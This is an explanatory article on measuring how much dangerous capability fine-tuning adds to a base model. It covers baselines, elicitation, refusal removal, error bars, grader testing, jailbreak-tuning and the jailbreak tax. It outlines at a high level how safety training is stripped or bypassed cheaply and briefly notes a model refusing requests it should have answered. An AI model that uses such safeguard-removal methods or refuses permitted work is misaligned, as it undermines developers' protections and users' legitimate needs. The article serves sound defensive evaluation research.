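# Measuring How Much Dangerous Capability Fine-Tuning Adds to a Base Model

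## What fine-tuning changes and why the base model matters

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Companies fine-tune models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do specialised work such as reading medical scans, and anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it again. Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score on tests of dangerous capability, which measure whether the model could help someone to, for example, mount a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Evaluators can calculate this *score gain* by comparing the two test results, but explaining it is harder, because some or all of it may come from an ability that the model already had and the first test failed to bring out. To find out how much dangerous capability a fine-tune added, an evaluator therefore has to establish what the *base model* could already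 do.

"Base model" has two meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the model produced by the first and largest stage of training. When someone measures what a particular fine-tune changed, the base model is whatever model the fine-tuner started from. That may be the raw model from the first stage or, as in the example below, a finished assistant that a company has already trained to chat and to refuse harmful requests.

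### How developers build and modify a model

A language model consists of a very large number of numerical parameters, or *weights*, which determine what text it produces in response to its input. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, *pretraining*, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, and it gradually gets better at predicting them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Later fine-tuning on a few thousand examples therefore adjusts a model that has already processed trillions of words and word fragments, possibly including a good deal of virology or computer security.

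The training that follows mostly uses two methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* gives the model sample inputs with the desired outputs and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. *Reinforcement learning* lets the model produce its own outputs and rewards the good ones, based on human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. *Safety training* applies these methods to make the model behave safely, which includes producing *refusals*, answers in which the model declines to help. Safety training changes how a model responds to requests, but it may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it difficult to remove knowledge once a model has learned it.

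Fine-tuning can leave the original weights frozen and train a small addition to them, called a *low-rank adapter*. For example, a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter could replace *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The fine-tuner then trains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original count, which saves memory and money. The adapter also helps with measurement, because an evaluator who has it as a separate file can remove it and recover the base model exactly.

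A model's performance can also change while its weights stay the same. *Tool access* lets it search the web or execute code. *Scaffolding* is software around the model that lets it plan, retry, keep notes and act over many steps. The number of attempts also matters, and evaluators account for it with *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Amazon (2026) reported a pass@1 of 74.2% for its Ergo model on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, which means that Ergo solved that share of the tasks with one attempt at each. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 2%, that chance rises from 2% with one attempt to 87% with a hundred.

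### What a dangerous-capability evaluation tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. The tasks are chosen to resemble what a person would need to be able to do to cause serious harm. They are stand-ins because running the real tasks would be unsafe or illegal.

In biology, one common type of benchmark tests whether a model understands laboratory protocols, the written procedures for experiments. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment of a Meta model, cites a benchmark of this type and a broader one on biology research. Neither skill is harmful in itself, but evaluators care about them because reliable help with laboratory work would remove one obstacle for a person with little training who wanted to cause harm.

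Cybersecurity tests can come closer to the activity they represent. Many use *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model has to find hidden information or get past the defences of a practice system. *CyberDualEval* (2026) contains 430 tasks built on existing software vulnerabilities. It separates analysing a flaw, demonstrating that it is real, and producing a working exploit, because defenders also need the early phases. *CyberDualEval* therefore assesses how much additional effort someone would need to turn a model's answer into a harmful capability, which a single overall score cannot show.

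In both fields, the score measures the model's performance on the test. Measuring *human uplift*, meaning how much more people achieve with the model than without it, requires a separate study with human participants.

### One score gain, four possible causes

Suppose an evaluator tests an *open-weight* assistant, one whose weights anybody can download, on 200 questions about laboratory protocols, and it answers 6 correctly (3%). A third party then fine-tunes the assistant on several thousand biology examples. When the evaluator repeats the test, the new version answers 130 correctly (65%). These numbers are invented, but evaluators have to interpret results like them and decide whether the fine-tuning created a dangerous capability.

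The fine-tuning may only have removed refusals. If the assistant declined 190 of the 200 questions and the scoring rule counted refusals as wrong answers, its 3% score was almost no evidence of how much biology it knew. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open-weight policy, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else. An ordinary biology dataset could have had the same effect here, even if the fine-tuner didn't intend it.

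The assistant may instead have attempted every question and failed most of them even though its weights encoded the ability to answer them. This is a *latent capability*, an ability that a model's ordinary answers do not show. The model might have misunderstood the form of answer required, or produced the right answer only on rare attempts. Bringing out such an ability, by prompting, repeated sampling or light training, is *elicitation*. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, counting training as elicitation if it only makes behaviours already within the model's accessible range more reliable. Under this definition, a gain after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could come from elicitation or from a new ability, although people often assume that supervised fine-tuning brings out old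 abilities and reinforcement learning discovers new ones.

The several thousand biology examples may also have *taught* the model knowledge or a skill that its weights lacked, perhaps because the pretraining data contained little of it or because the developer had filtered it out. Of the four causes, this is the only one in which the fine-tuning data gave the model a new ability.

Finally, the two tests may have used different tools. If the evaluator provided a search engine only in the second test, some of the 65% is due to the search engine. The effect can be large. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when given a text containing the answers.

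The causes can operate together. A fine-tune that weakens refusals also exposes any latent ability behind them, and a model that has learned some biology may make better use of a search engine. The evaluator can't separate the causes by looking at the starting score either. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent capability and an absent one can produce identical results before training, and that in both cases accuracy may rise as training data is added. The evaluator in the example therefore needs further experiments on the base model to interpret the scores of 3% and 65%.

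### Why the cause matters

Whether fine-tuning elicits a latent capability or teaches a new one affects who else could produce the same result. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with very little data and computing power, whereas the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable.

Their simplest illustration is the question "What is 2 + 2?". The answers "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct in some setting, and a model that can produce all of them may need only one example to pick out the kind of answer the user wants. If 1,024 rules are equally plausible and a single example is consistent with only one of them, that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty (since 2^10 = 1,024), even if its label is just yes or no. An example can therefore indicate which of the model's existing skills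 applies without containing that skill.

Teaching looks more like collecting a full set of cards from random packets. If a task requires *n* separate concepts and each training example covers one at random, a learner needs on average *n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) examples to see every concept at least once. That is about 519 examples for 100 concepts and about 7,485 for 1,000. Somebody also has to obtain the examples and check that they are correct, which takes expertise in a hazardous field. Donoway and colleagues offer both models as conceptual illustrations and do not claim that real networks learn this neatly, but the asymmetry they describe is the main reason to care about what caused a gain.

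Removing refusals costs even less. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier research in which one team reversed a model's safety training for under $200 of computing, and another removed protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. If the 62-point gain in the example came only from removing refusals, the safest assumption is that anyone with a modest budget could already have produced the 65% model.

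It is less certain how much protection the difficulty of teaching a model an ability provides. Computing power is rarely the obstacle. Casper and colleagues observe that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, going further may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The remaining obstacle is getting suitable data, and they consider it an open question whether that is a meaningful bottleneck. Stronger models can make the data easier to get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a state-of-the-art model. Evaluators who find that fine-tuning taught a model the ability should therefore also assess how hard it would be for others to obtain the training data.

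### Who needs the answer

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has the most at stake, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The developer has to judge both the released model and the versions others will make from it. If testing finds a latent capability, release would in effect give it to everyone willing to do a little fine-tuning, so the developer might withhold the weights or retrain the model on filtered data. If the capability appears only after extensive training on scarce data, release is easier to defend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only 3 to 12 months. Its priorities include testing models before release by deliberately retraining them for harm. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one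 frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of its newest model. The company says the model's offensive cyber capabilities are lower as a result, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). How long the reduction lasts once other people have the model depends on whether the ability is absent from the weights or merely harder to bring out, and testing the released model alone cannot determine which.

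A company that sells fine-tuning access trains the model on data the customer uploads and keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can inspect the data, test the result and withdraw the service. Which safeguard it should rely on depends on whether it is worried about fine-tuning teaching the model a hazardous skill or unlocking one the model already has. Teaching a skill requires training data that contains it, which a filter on uploads might catch. Unlocking a latent skill may require only harmless-looking examples, in which case the company has to test each fine-tuned model or monitor its outputs.

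Most people and firms that publish modified models have ordinary reasons for doing so. Amazon, for instance, says one benefit of open weights is that users can customise Ergo with their own data. Others modify models specifically to remove the safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models of this kind. A publisher who finds that a modified model scores higher than its base model can repeat the safety training if refusals have weakened, or withhold the model and its dataset if the model learned something hazardous from the data. The publisher may also want to know the *marginal risk*, which is the risk that the new version adds to what other available models and tools already make possible.

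The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues add that such models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, in different jurisdictions. Knowing where a score gain came from would give regulators a starting point for assigning responsibility. If the capability was latent in the base model, they could look first to the developer who trained and released it. If fine-tuning taught the capability, they could look to the fine-tuner and perhaps the data supplier, and if the gain came from tools, to whoever assembled the system. Responsibility need not match the source of the gain exactly. Someone who deliberately removes a capable model's refusals adds no ability to it, but may still deserve much of the blame for what people then do with it.

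## Choosing the baselines and the score

An evaluator needs more than a single before-and-after comparison to work out how much each possible cause contributed to a score gain. The evaluator also has to decide what to count in the score and check that the differences between scores are larger than the noise in the test. In the example below, the base model is an open-weight assistant, and a third party has fine-tuned it on material from a hazardous field.

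### A ladder of five scores

One workable design collects five scores on the same test and changes one thing at a time. The numbers here are invented.

| Score | What the evaluator tests | Result | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | The released model, with its safety training in place | 2% | |
| S1 | The same model without refusals | 31% | 29 points |
| S2 | The refusal-free base model at its best elicited level | 40% | 9 points |
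| S3 | The model after fine-tuning on the hazardous field | 46% | 6 points |
| S4 | The fine-tuned model with tools | 58% | 12 points |

The fine-tuned model scores 44 points higher than the released one (from S0 to S3), but only 6 of those points come from the fine-tune. Removing refusals accounts for 29, and another 9 come from latent ability that the evaluator could bring out without any training in the field. Testing only these two models would therefore overstate the fine-tune's contribution about sevenfold.

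For S1, developers can use a *helpful-only version* of the model, which does not refuse requests. S2 is harder to establish because it depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches for the base model's best performance. If the search is weak, S2 comes out too low, and the comparison overstates how much capability fine-tuning added.

Research on ordinary reasoning benchmarks suggests that this error can be large. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares base models with versions fine-tuned for reasoning, which led by 27 points on average. After a round of reinforcement learning made the base models equally familiar with the task, the lead almost disappeared, and one base model beat several of its fine-tuned variants. Careless testing can have the same effect. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to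 replicate seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with better reasoning. It did not reproduce the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than earlier tests had.

The evaluator should put the same effort into S3 as into S2. If the base model gets fifty variations of the prompt and the fine-tuned model gets one, the 6-point difference will be too small. Tools need similar care. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss for biology in an environment with web browsing. Comparing such a model with a base model that cannot browse would combine the steps to S3 and S4 into one number. Even with all five scores, the size of each step can depend on the order of the steps, because tools might have helped the base model more or less than the fine-tuned one.

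All five scores must also count success the same way. Suppose a fine-tune doubles the chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, from 5% to 10%. With one attempt per task, the gain is 5 points. With ten attempts, the scores are 40% and 65%, a gain of 25 points. With a hundred attempts, both versions solve nearly everything, and the gain is less than 1 point. An evaluator who picks the number of attempts after seeing the results can therefore make the same fine-tune look important or trivial.

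### How noise affects a small gain

The 6-point gain in the example may be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. The *standard error* of a score describes how far it would typically fall from the true value in a new sample of questions. If each of *n* questions is marked right or wrong, and the model gets a share *p* right, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

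With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.9 points for the base model's 40% and 5.0 points for the fine-tuned model's 46%. If the two versions answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 4.9² + 5.0², or about 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point gain. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, from −7.7 to 19.7 points. The results are therefore compatible with fine-tuning having reduced the model's ability or having added nearly 20 points.

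The misleading 44-point gain looks far more reliable, with an interval of about 34 to 54 points. Confidence intervals account for chance but don't correct a badly chosen baseline.

Asking both versions the same questions reduces the noise, because some questions are hard for almost any model and that difficulty cancels out of the difference. Suppose the fine-tuned model gets 14 questions right that the base model missed, and misses 8 that the base model got right. The gain is still 6 points, but now only the 22 questions on which the versions differ contribute to the uncertainty, and the standard error falls to 4.7 points. This fits a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) that on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score.

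Averaging over repeated answers to each question reduces the noise further. Wang separates the variation from the choice of questions from the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging shrinks only the second kind, but that kind is usually larger. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from varying answers. If it were exactly half in the example, ten answers per question from each version would reduce the total standard error to about 2.5 points.

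| Design with 100 questions | Standard error | 95% interval for the 6-point gain | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 7.0 points | −7.7 to 19.7 | about 1,065 per version |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4.7 points | −3.1 to 15.1 | about 470 |
| Same questions, ten answers each | 2.5 points | 1.2 to 10.8 | about 130 |

The last column uses Miller's approach to sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 7.85 × *V*/*δ*² questions, where *V* is the variance of the difference on a single question. Because *δ* is squared, detecting a 3-point gain takes four times as many questions as detecting a 6-point gain.

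These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If a test asks five questions about each of twenty laboratory protocols, a model that misunderstands one protocol may get all five wrong, so the test provides less information than 100 independent questions would. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage. Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent either, so an evaluator with ten answers to each of 100 questions should first average the ten answers to each question, rather than treat all 1,000 answers as independent results.

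The standard formula is also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it usually produces error bars that are far too small on specialised benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Its interval can also include a negative score, which is impossible. For the released model's 2 correct answers out of 100, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative for proportions, runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

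Single runs on small tests are also unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs of nine models on three mathematics tests, with only the random seed changing. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points. One of the tests had 30 questions, so each correct answer added about 3 points to the score.

Repeating the same fine-tuning run with a different random seed can change a model's score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a Greek-language reasoning model three times, changing only the seed, and the scores varied by more than the effect of any change it tested to the data or training recipe. An evaluator who wants to know what anyone could achieve with a certain dataset should therefore train several models, since a single run shows only one possible outcome. An evaluator concerned with one particular published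 model only needs to test that model well, because its weights are fixed.

Evaluators also have to choose which questions the score should represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the broader set of similar questions. Estimates of the broader accuracy have wider confidence intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark questions but not on the broader set. Dangerous-capability tests stand in for other tasks, so the broader accuracy is usually the relevant measure.

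### Performance gap recovered

A gain of 6 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much room there was for improvement. Some researchers therefore express the gain as a share of the distance between a weak model and a strong one, called the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here *m* is the score on the chosen test, *W* is the weak model before fine-tuning, *F* is the same model after fine-tuning and *S* is the strong reference model. A PGR of 0 means fine-tuning did not change the score, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means it raised the score to match the reference model's. The value is negative if fine-tuning lowered the score and exceeds 100% if the fine-tuned model scores higher than the reference. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid when the weak model outperforms the strong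 one.

The measure comes from research on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained a large model on labels from a small model and compared it with the same large model trained on correct labels. Their reference was therefore a ceiling for the model they were training. In dangerous-capability work, the reference is often a different model, and its score depends on which model the evaluator picks.

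With the base model at 40% and the fine-tuned model at 46%, a reference that scores 70% gives a PGR of 6/30, or 20%. A weaker reference at 55% doubles PGR to 40%, and a stronger one at 90% reduces it to 12%, even though the fine-tuned model is the same. PGR also depends on the weak baseline. With the 70% reference, starting from the refusal-free score of 31% raises PGR to 38%, and starting from the released model's 2% raises it to 65%.

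Noise in the scores also makes PGR noisy. In the unpaired test with 100 questions, the interval of −7.7 to 19.7 points corresponds to a PGR between −26% and 66%, even if the 30-point gap to the reference is exact. When that gap is small, a small error in either baseline can change PGR greatly.

### A worked case

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used PGR to measure how much four open-weight models improved on eight hazardous chemistry tasks after training on text from a stronger model. The reference was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested with its refusals bypassed. They also started from versions of the open-weight models that did not refuse, so lost refusals cannot explain the gains. However, this baseline is closer to S1 than to S2, and part of the improvement may be latent ability that the training brought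 out.

Of the two Meta models in the study, Llama 3.3 70B had an average PGR of 38.8% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had an average of 24.7%. To test whether the stronger model's text caused these results, Kaunismaa and colleagues ran two control fine-tunes with roughly similar amounts of data.

In the first control, Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned each open-weight model on text it had generated itself, using the same procedure. This tests whether the training procedure alone raises the score, for example by getting the model used to writing long technical answers. The second control used open-source chemistry textbooks to approximate what someone could gain from public material. Both controls produced little improvement or made the models worse. The gain therefore seems to depend on something in the stronger model's text, although the textbook comparison is weaker evidence because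 textbooks are continuous prose rather than prompts with answers. The researchers also briefly studied a version that converted the textbooks into prompts with answers.

Fine-tuning on text with similar length and formatting but less related subjects produced much smaller gains, which suggests that the models did more than learn to imitate the stronger model's style. Style could still account for some of the gain.

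Length was a more serious problem because longer answers tended to score higher, and the open-weight models wrote shorter answers than the reference. On the task where length mattered most for Llama 3.3 70B, each additional 1,000 characters raised the score by about 11% of the performance gap. Kaunismaa and colleagues calculated that if fine-tuning had doubled the average answer from 4,000 to 8,000 characters, the added length alone might have produced an apparent gain of 44%, more than the gain they reported for that model. They therefore steered all the models towards answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded answers that were more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter. They applied this control in every experiment except an earlier one on the effect of dataset size.

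*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found the same effect in medicine. It asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to the same clinical cases, and both models' scores rose with length. Controlling for length can go too far, though, because a longer answer may be better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that in one set of generated texts, the longer of two outputs was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of comparisons. When length and quality are so closely related, an evaluator cannot easily separate a bias towards length from a preference for more useful content. Holding length fixed, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did, gives a cautious estimate that may leave out some real improvement.

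The 38.8% is an equally weighted average of PGRs calculated separately for each task. They excluded any task on which the reference did not beat the weak model by at least four standard errors. The exclusion prevents tiny gaps from producing extreme values, but it also means the average describes only tasks on which the reference was clearly ahead. Their standard errors reflect variation in the fine-tuned model's answers, but not uncertainty in the other two models' average scores. The calculation also treats the tasks as fixed, so the standard errors don't indicate how well the result would carry over to other tasks in the same field.

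An average can hide losses as well. On four of the tasks, Kaunismaa and colleagues checked whether answers from Llama 3.3 70B contained a piece of essential knowledge. After fine-tuning, the share of answers containing it rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two. Since PGR combines gains and losses into one number, a modest value could mean that little changed or that the model learned some things and forgot others.

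### Testing the grader

Multiple-choice tests can be scored with an answer key, but long written answers need a grader. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared two grading methods. A *keyword rubric* counts how many expected technical terms appear in an answer. An *anchored comparison* uses another language model to compare the answer with reference answers, step by step, and judge which is more likely to work. The 38.8% figure for the fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B comes from anchored comparisons. With the keyword rubric, it was 61.5%.

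To decide which number was more believable, the researchers tested the graders, first by planting realistic technical mistakes in good answers. The rubrics lowered the score for 10.5% of the mistakes and the anchored comparisons for 50.9%. Keyword counting misses many such mistakes because an answer can contain all the right terms and still put the steps in an impossible order. Even the anchored comparisons missed about half of the mistakes, although they caught 73% of the most obvious ones.

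Kaunismaa and colleagues then asked chemistry experts to choose the more useful answer in 120 pairs. Anchored comparisons agreed with the experts 88% of the time and rubrics 75%. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts 72% of the time, so rubrics were barely better than length. When the researchers also considered how strongly the experts preferred one answer, rubrics did worse than length, with a rank correlation of 0.32 against 0.43, while anchored comparisons reached 0.54. The experts covered only four of the eight tasks, and agreement about which of two answers is better does not show that either would work in practice.

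A third test used harmless, expert-checked procedures from a chemistry journal. These procedures scored about 40% on the rubrics, roughly the same as answers from Llama 3.3 70B and far below the 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In anchored comparisons, the published procedures ranked first, scoring 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 2.6 for Claude and 0.8 for Llama. Kaunismaa and colleagues caution that the journal questions were unusually difficult for the models, which probably made the rubrics look worse than they were on the main tasks.

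How the researchers built the rubrics may explain part of the difference between 61.5% and 38.8%. The rubric keywords came from answers by a version of Claude, and the fine-tuned models had trained on text from a closely related version. A model could pick up Claude's vocabulary and gain rubric points without making fewer mistakes. The anchored comparisons partly share this problem, since some of their reference answers also came from Claude.

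The choice of AI judge adds another source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges rate the same 141 responses on a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, including their disagreements about particular responses and their reactions to different wordings of the instructions. Error bars that ignored choices such as the judge and the wording were 53% to 70% too small in the safety test and a separate test of political ideology. Adding questions does not remove this error. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

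When one judge grades both the base model and the fine-tuned model, its general strictness or leniency mostly cancels out of the difference between their scores. A bias towards the fine-tuned model's writing style still distorts the measured gain, and averaging over several judges helps only if they do not share that bias. Averaging can also bring in less accurate judges. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried four AI judges before choosing one, and the runner-up caught only 34.3% of the planted mistakes. It would be better to test each candidate on answers of known quality first, then average over those that perform well.

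## Separating refusal from inability

In the hypothetical series of scores, removing refusals added 29 points, more than any other step. An evaluator who tests only the released model doesn't measure that gain. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer.

A model's score equals the share of questions it attempts multiplied by its accuracy on those attempts. Suppose the released model with the 2% score refused 94 of the 100 questions and answered 2 of the other 6 correctly. Its 33% accuracy on those six is an unreliable estimate of its ability. With so few attempts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 70%, and the model may have attempted the most innocent-looking questions, which may be easier than the rest.

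The same model can be released in two forms that would score very differently on tests of dangerous capability. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

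### Sorting the failures

A model may also withhold dangerous information without refusing outright, by answering only the safe part of a question. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports progress in "safely completing" unsafe requests. A test that only looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would count a safe but incomplete answer as an attempt, and the grader would mistake the omission for a gap in the model's knowledge. If a version of the model that doesn't refuse supplies the missing part, the released model was probably withholding it.

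StrongREJECT, an automated grader, records whether a model refused and rates how specific and convincing any answer is. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings to compare two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 after modifying them to comply with harmful requests. The smaller model scored lower overall, 0.76 against 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because its answers were less specific and less convincing. The two models refused at similar rates (12% and 10%), so the lower score does not show that the smaller one was more resistant to tampering.

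The researchers also read ten answers from each of several models. Before any tampering, the pretrained version of Mistral-7B had a harmfulness score of 0.31, compared with 0.64 for the version trained to follow instructions. The pretrained version refused only one of the ten requests, and four of its other answers were incoherent, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it was safer.

An answer in the wrong format can look like ignorance too. A version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering scored 18% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, where similar models scored at least 40%. In 22% of its responses it gave no option letter, usually writing out the option's text instead, and the automatic grader marked these answers wrong. A more flexible grader raised the score to 24%. Most of the shortfall remained, so Hossain and colleagues concluded that the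 model had also lost some real ability.

### Testing a version that does not refuse

To measure how much refusals lower a score, an evaluator starts by counting refusals separately for each test and each version of the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has asked for this kind of data. One overall refusal rate is not enough because refusals can change between versions. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more requests that it should have answered. A cybersecurity score could therefore fall from one release to the next even if the model's ability stayed the same or improved.

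The evaluator then needs a helpful-only version of the model. Developers can make one, and Anthropic used one to test whether Mythos 5.1 could help run an influence campaign. Outside researchers usually can't access helpful-only versions of closed models. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers provide this access for research. Outsiders can make their own version of an open-weight model, but this means modifying the model whose ability they want to measure.

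Before using the helpful-only version, the evaluator compares it with the released model on harmless benchmarks. If the scores match, the helpful-only version has probably kept its general ability, and the evaluator can rerun the dangerous-capability test with the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and grader. The evaluator also counts refusals in the rerun, because some may remain. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct still refused about 10% of harmful requests on average after malicious tampering. If the model with the 31% score had refused a tenth of the questions, its accuracy on the rest would be about 34%.

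Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, made this kind of comparison for two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Most of the released Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related biology hardly changed. The researchers concluded that safety training had mainly suppressed compliance and left knowledge in place. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest, so removing refusals exposes more ability in a larger model.

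### Jailbreak-tuning and the claim of equal capability

A *jailbreak* gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) combined this idea with fine-tuning to produce compliant versions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most effective variants scored close to the maximum on StrongREJECT. The researchers warn that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases an "evil twin" that is "equally capable as the original model".

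If that is right, fine-tuning raised the score by giving access to an ability the model already had. The fine-tuning was far too brief to teach the model chemistry or hacking, so the detailed answers almost certainly drew on knowledge already in the weights. An evaluator should therefore attribute the gain to the step from S0 to S1, even though fine-tuning produced it.

The capability measurements support a weaker claim than "equally capable". Murphy and colleagues measured capability in only four models, all from OpenAI, by giving the original and fine-tuned versions 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Three scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, but the fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, got worse with every type of fine-tuning they tried.

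Even for the other three, the test could have missed a modest loss. If a model gets 85% of 570 questions right, the 95% interval for the difference between two separate scores extends about 4 points either way, although pairing the questions could narrow it. Each subject had only ten questions, too few to detect a loss confined to virology or computer security. The models were also told to begin with the letter of the answer, which tests knowledge more than the ability to work through a long problem.

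StrongREJECT does not fill the gap because it rewards specific and convincing answers even when they are wrong. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the grader does not check whether answers are correct or comprehensive, and that MMLU does not directly assess harmful capabilities. Their results are strong evidence that refusals disappeared and reasonable evidence that three models kept most of their general knowledge. They do not show how well any of the compliant versions would perform on a dangerous task.

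### When removing refusals lowers ability

Nikolić and colleagues designed an experiment to detect the loss that Murphy and colleagues might have missed. They took harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them, either through instructions or training or by rewording the questions to sound dangerous. They then used eight techniques to get past the refusals and compared the answers with the original model's. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

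Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after bypassing refusals) / original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so remaining refusals do not increase the tax. The tax reached 92%. On primary-school mathematics, one technique cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 91%, from roughly 94% to 8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers tested with its own safety training, lost up to 26%, even though some techniques got it to answer more than 99% of the questions. Techniques with similar success at getting answers reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so a refusal rate near zero is no evidence that ability has survived. Larger models were not reliably protected from these losses.

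The worst losses came from techniques that changed the prompt. Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, which fits the MMLU results for three of the OpenAI models. However, the fine-tuning only had to undo refusals that the researchers had added themselves, so the result may not hold for models with a developer's full safety training. Dombrowski and colleagues found a larger loss when they fine-tuned the released Llama models. An AI judge typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, with smaller losses in larger models. Another way of removing safeguards left the quality of answers almost unchanged, so the loss is avoidable.

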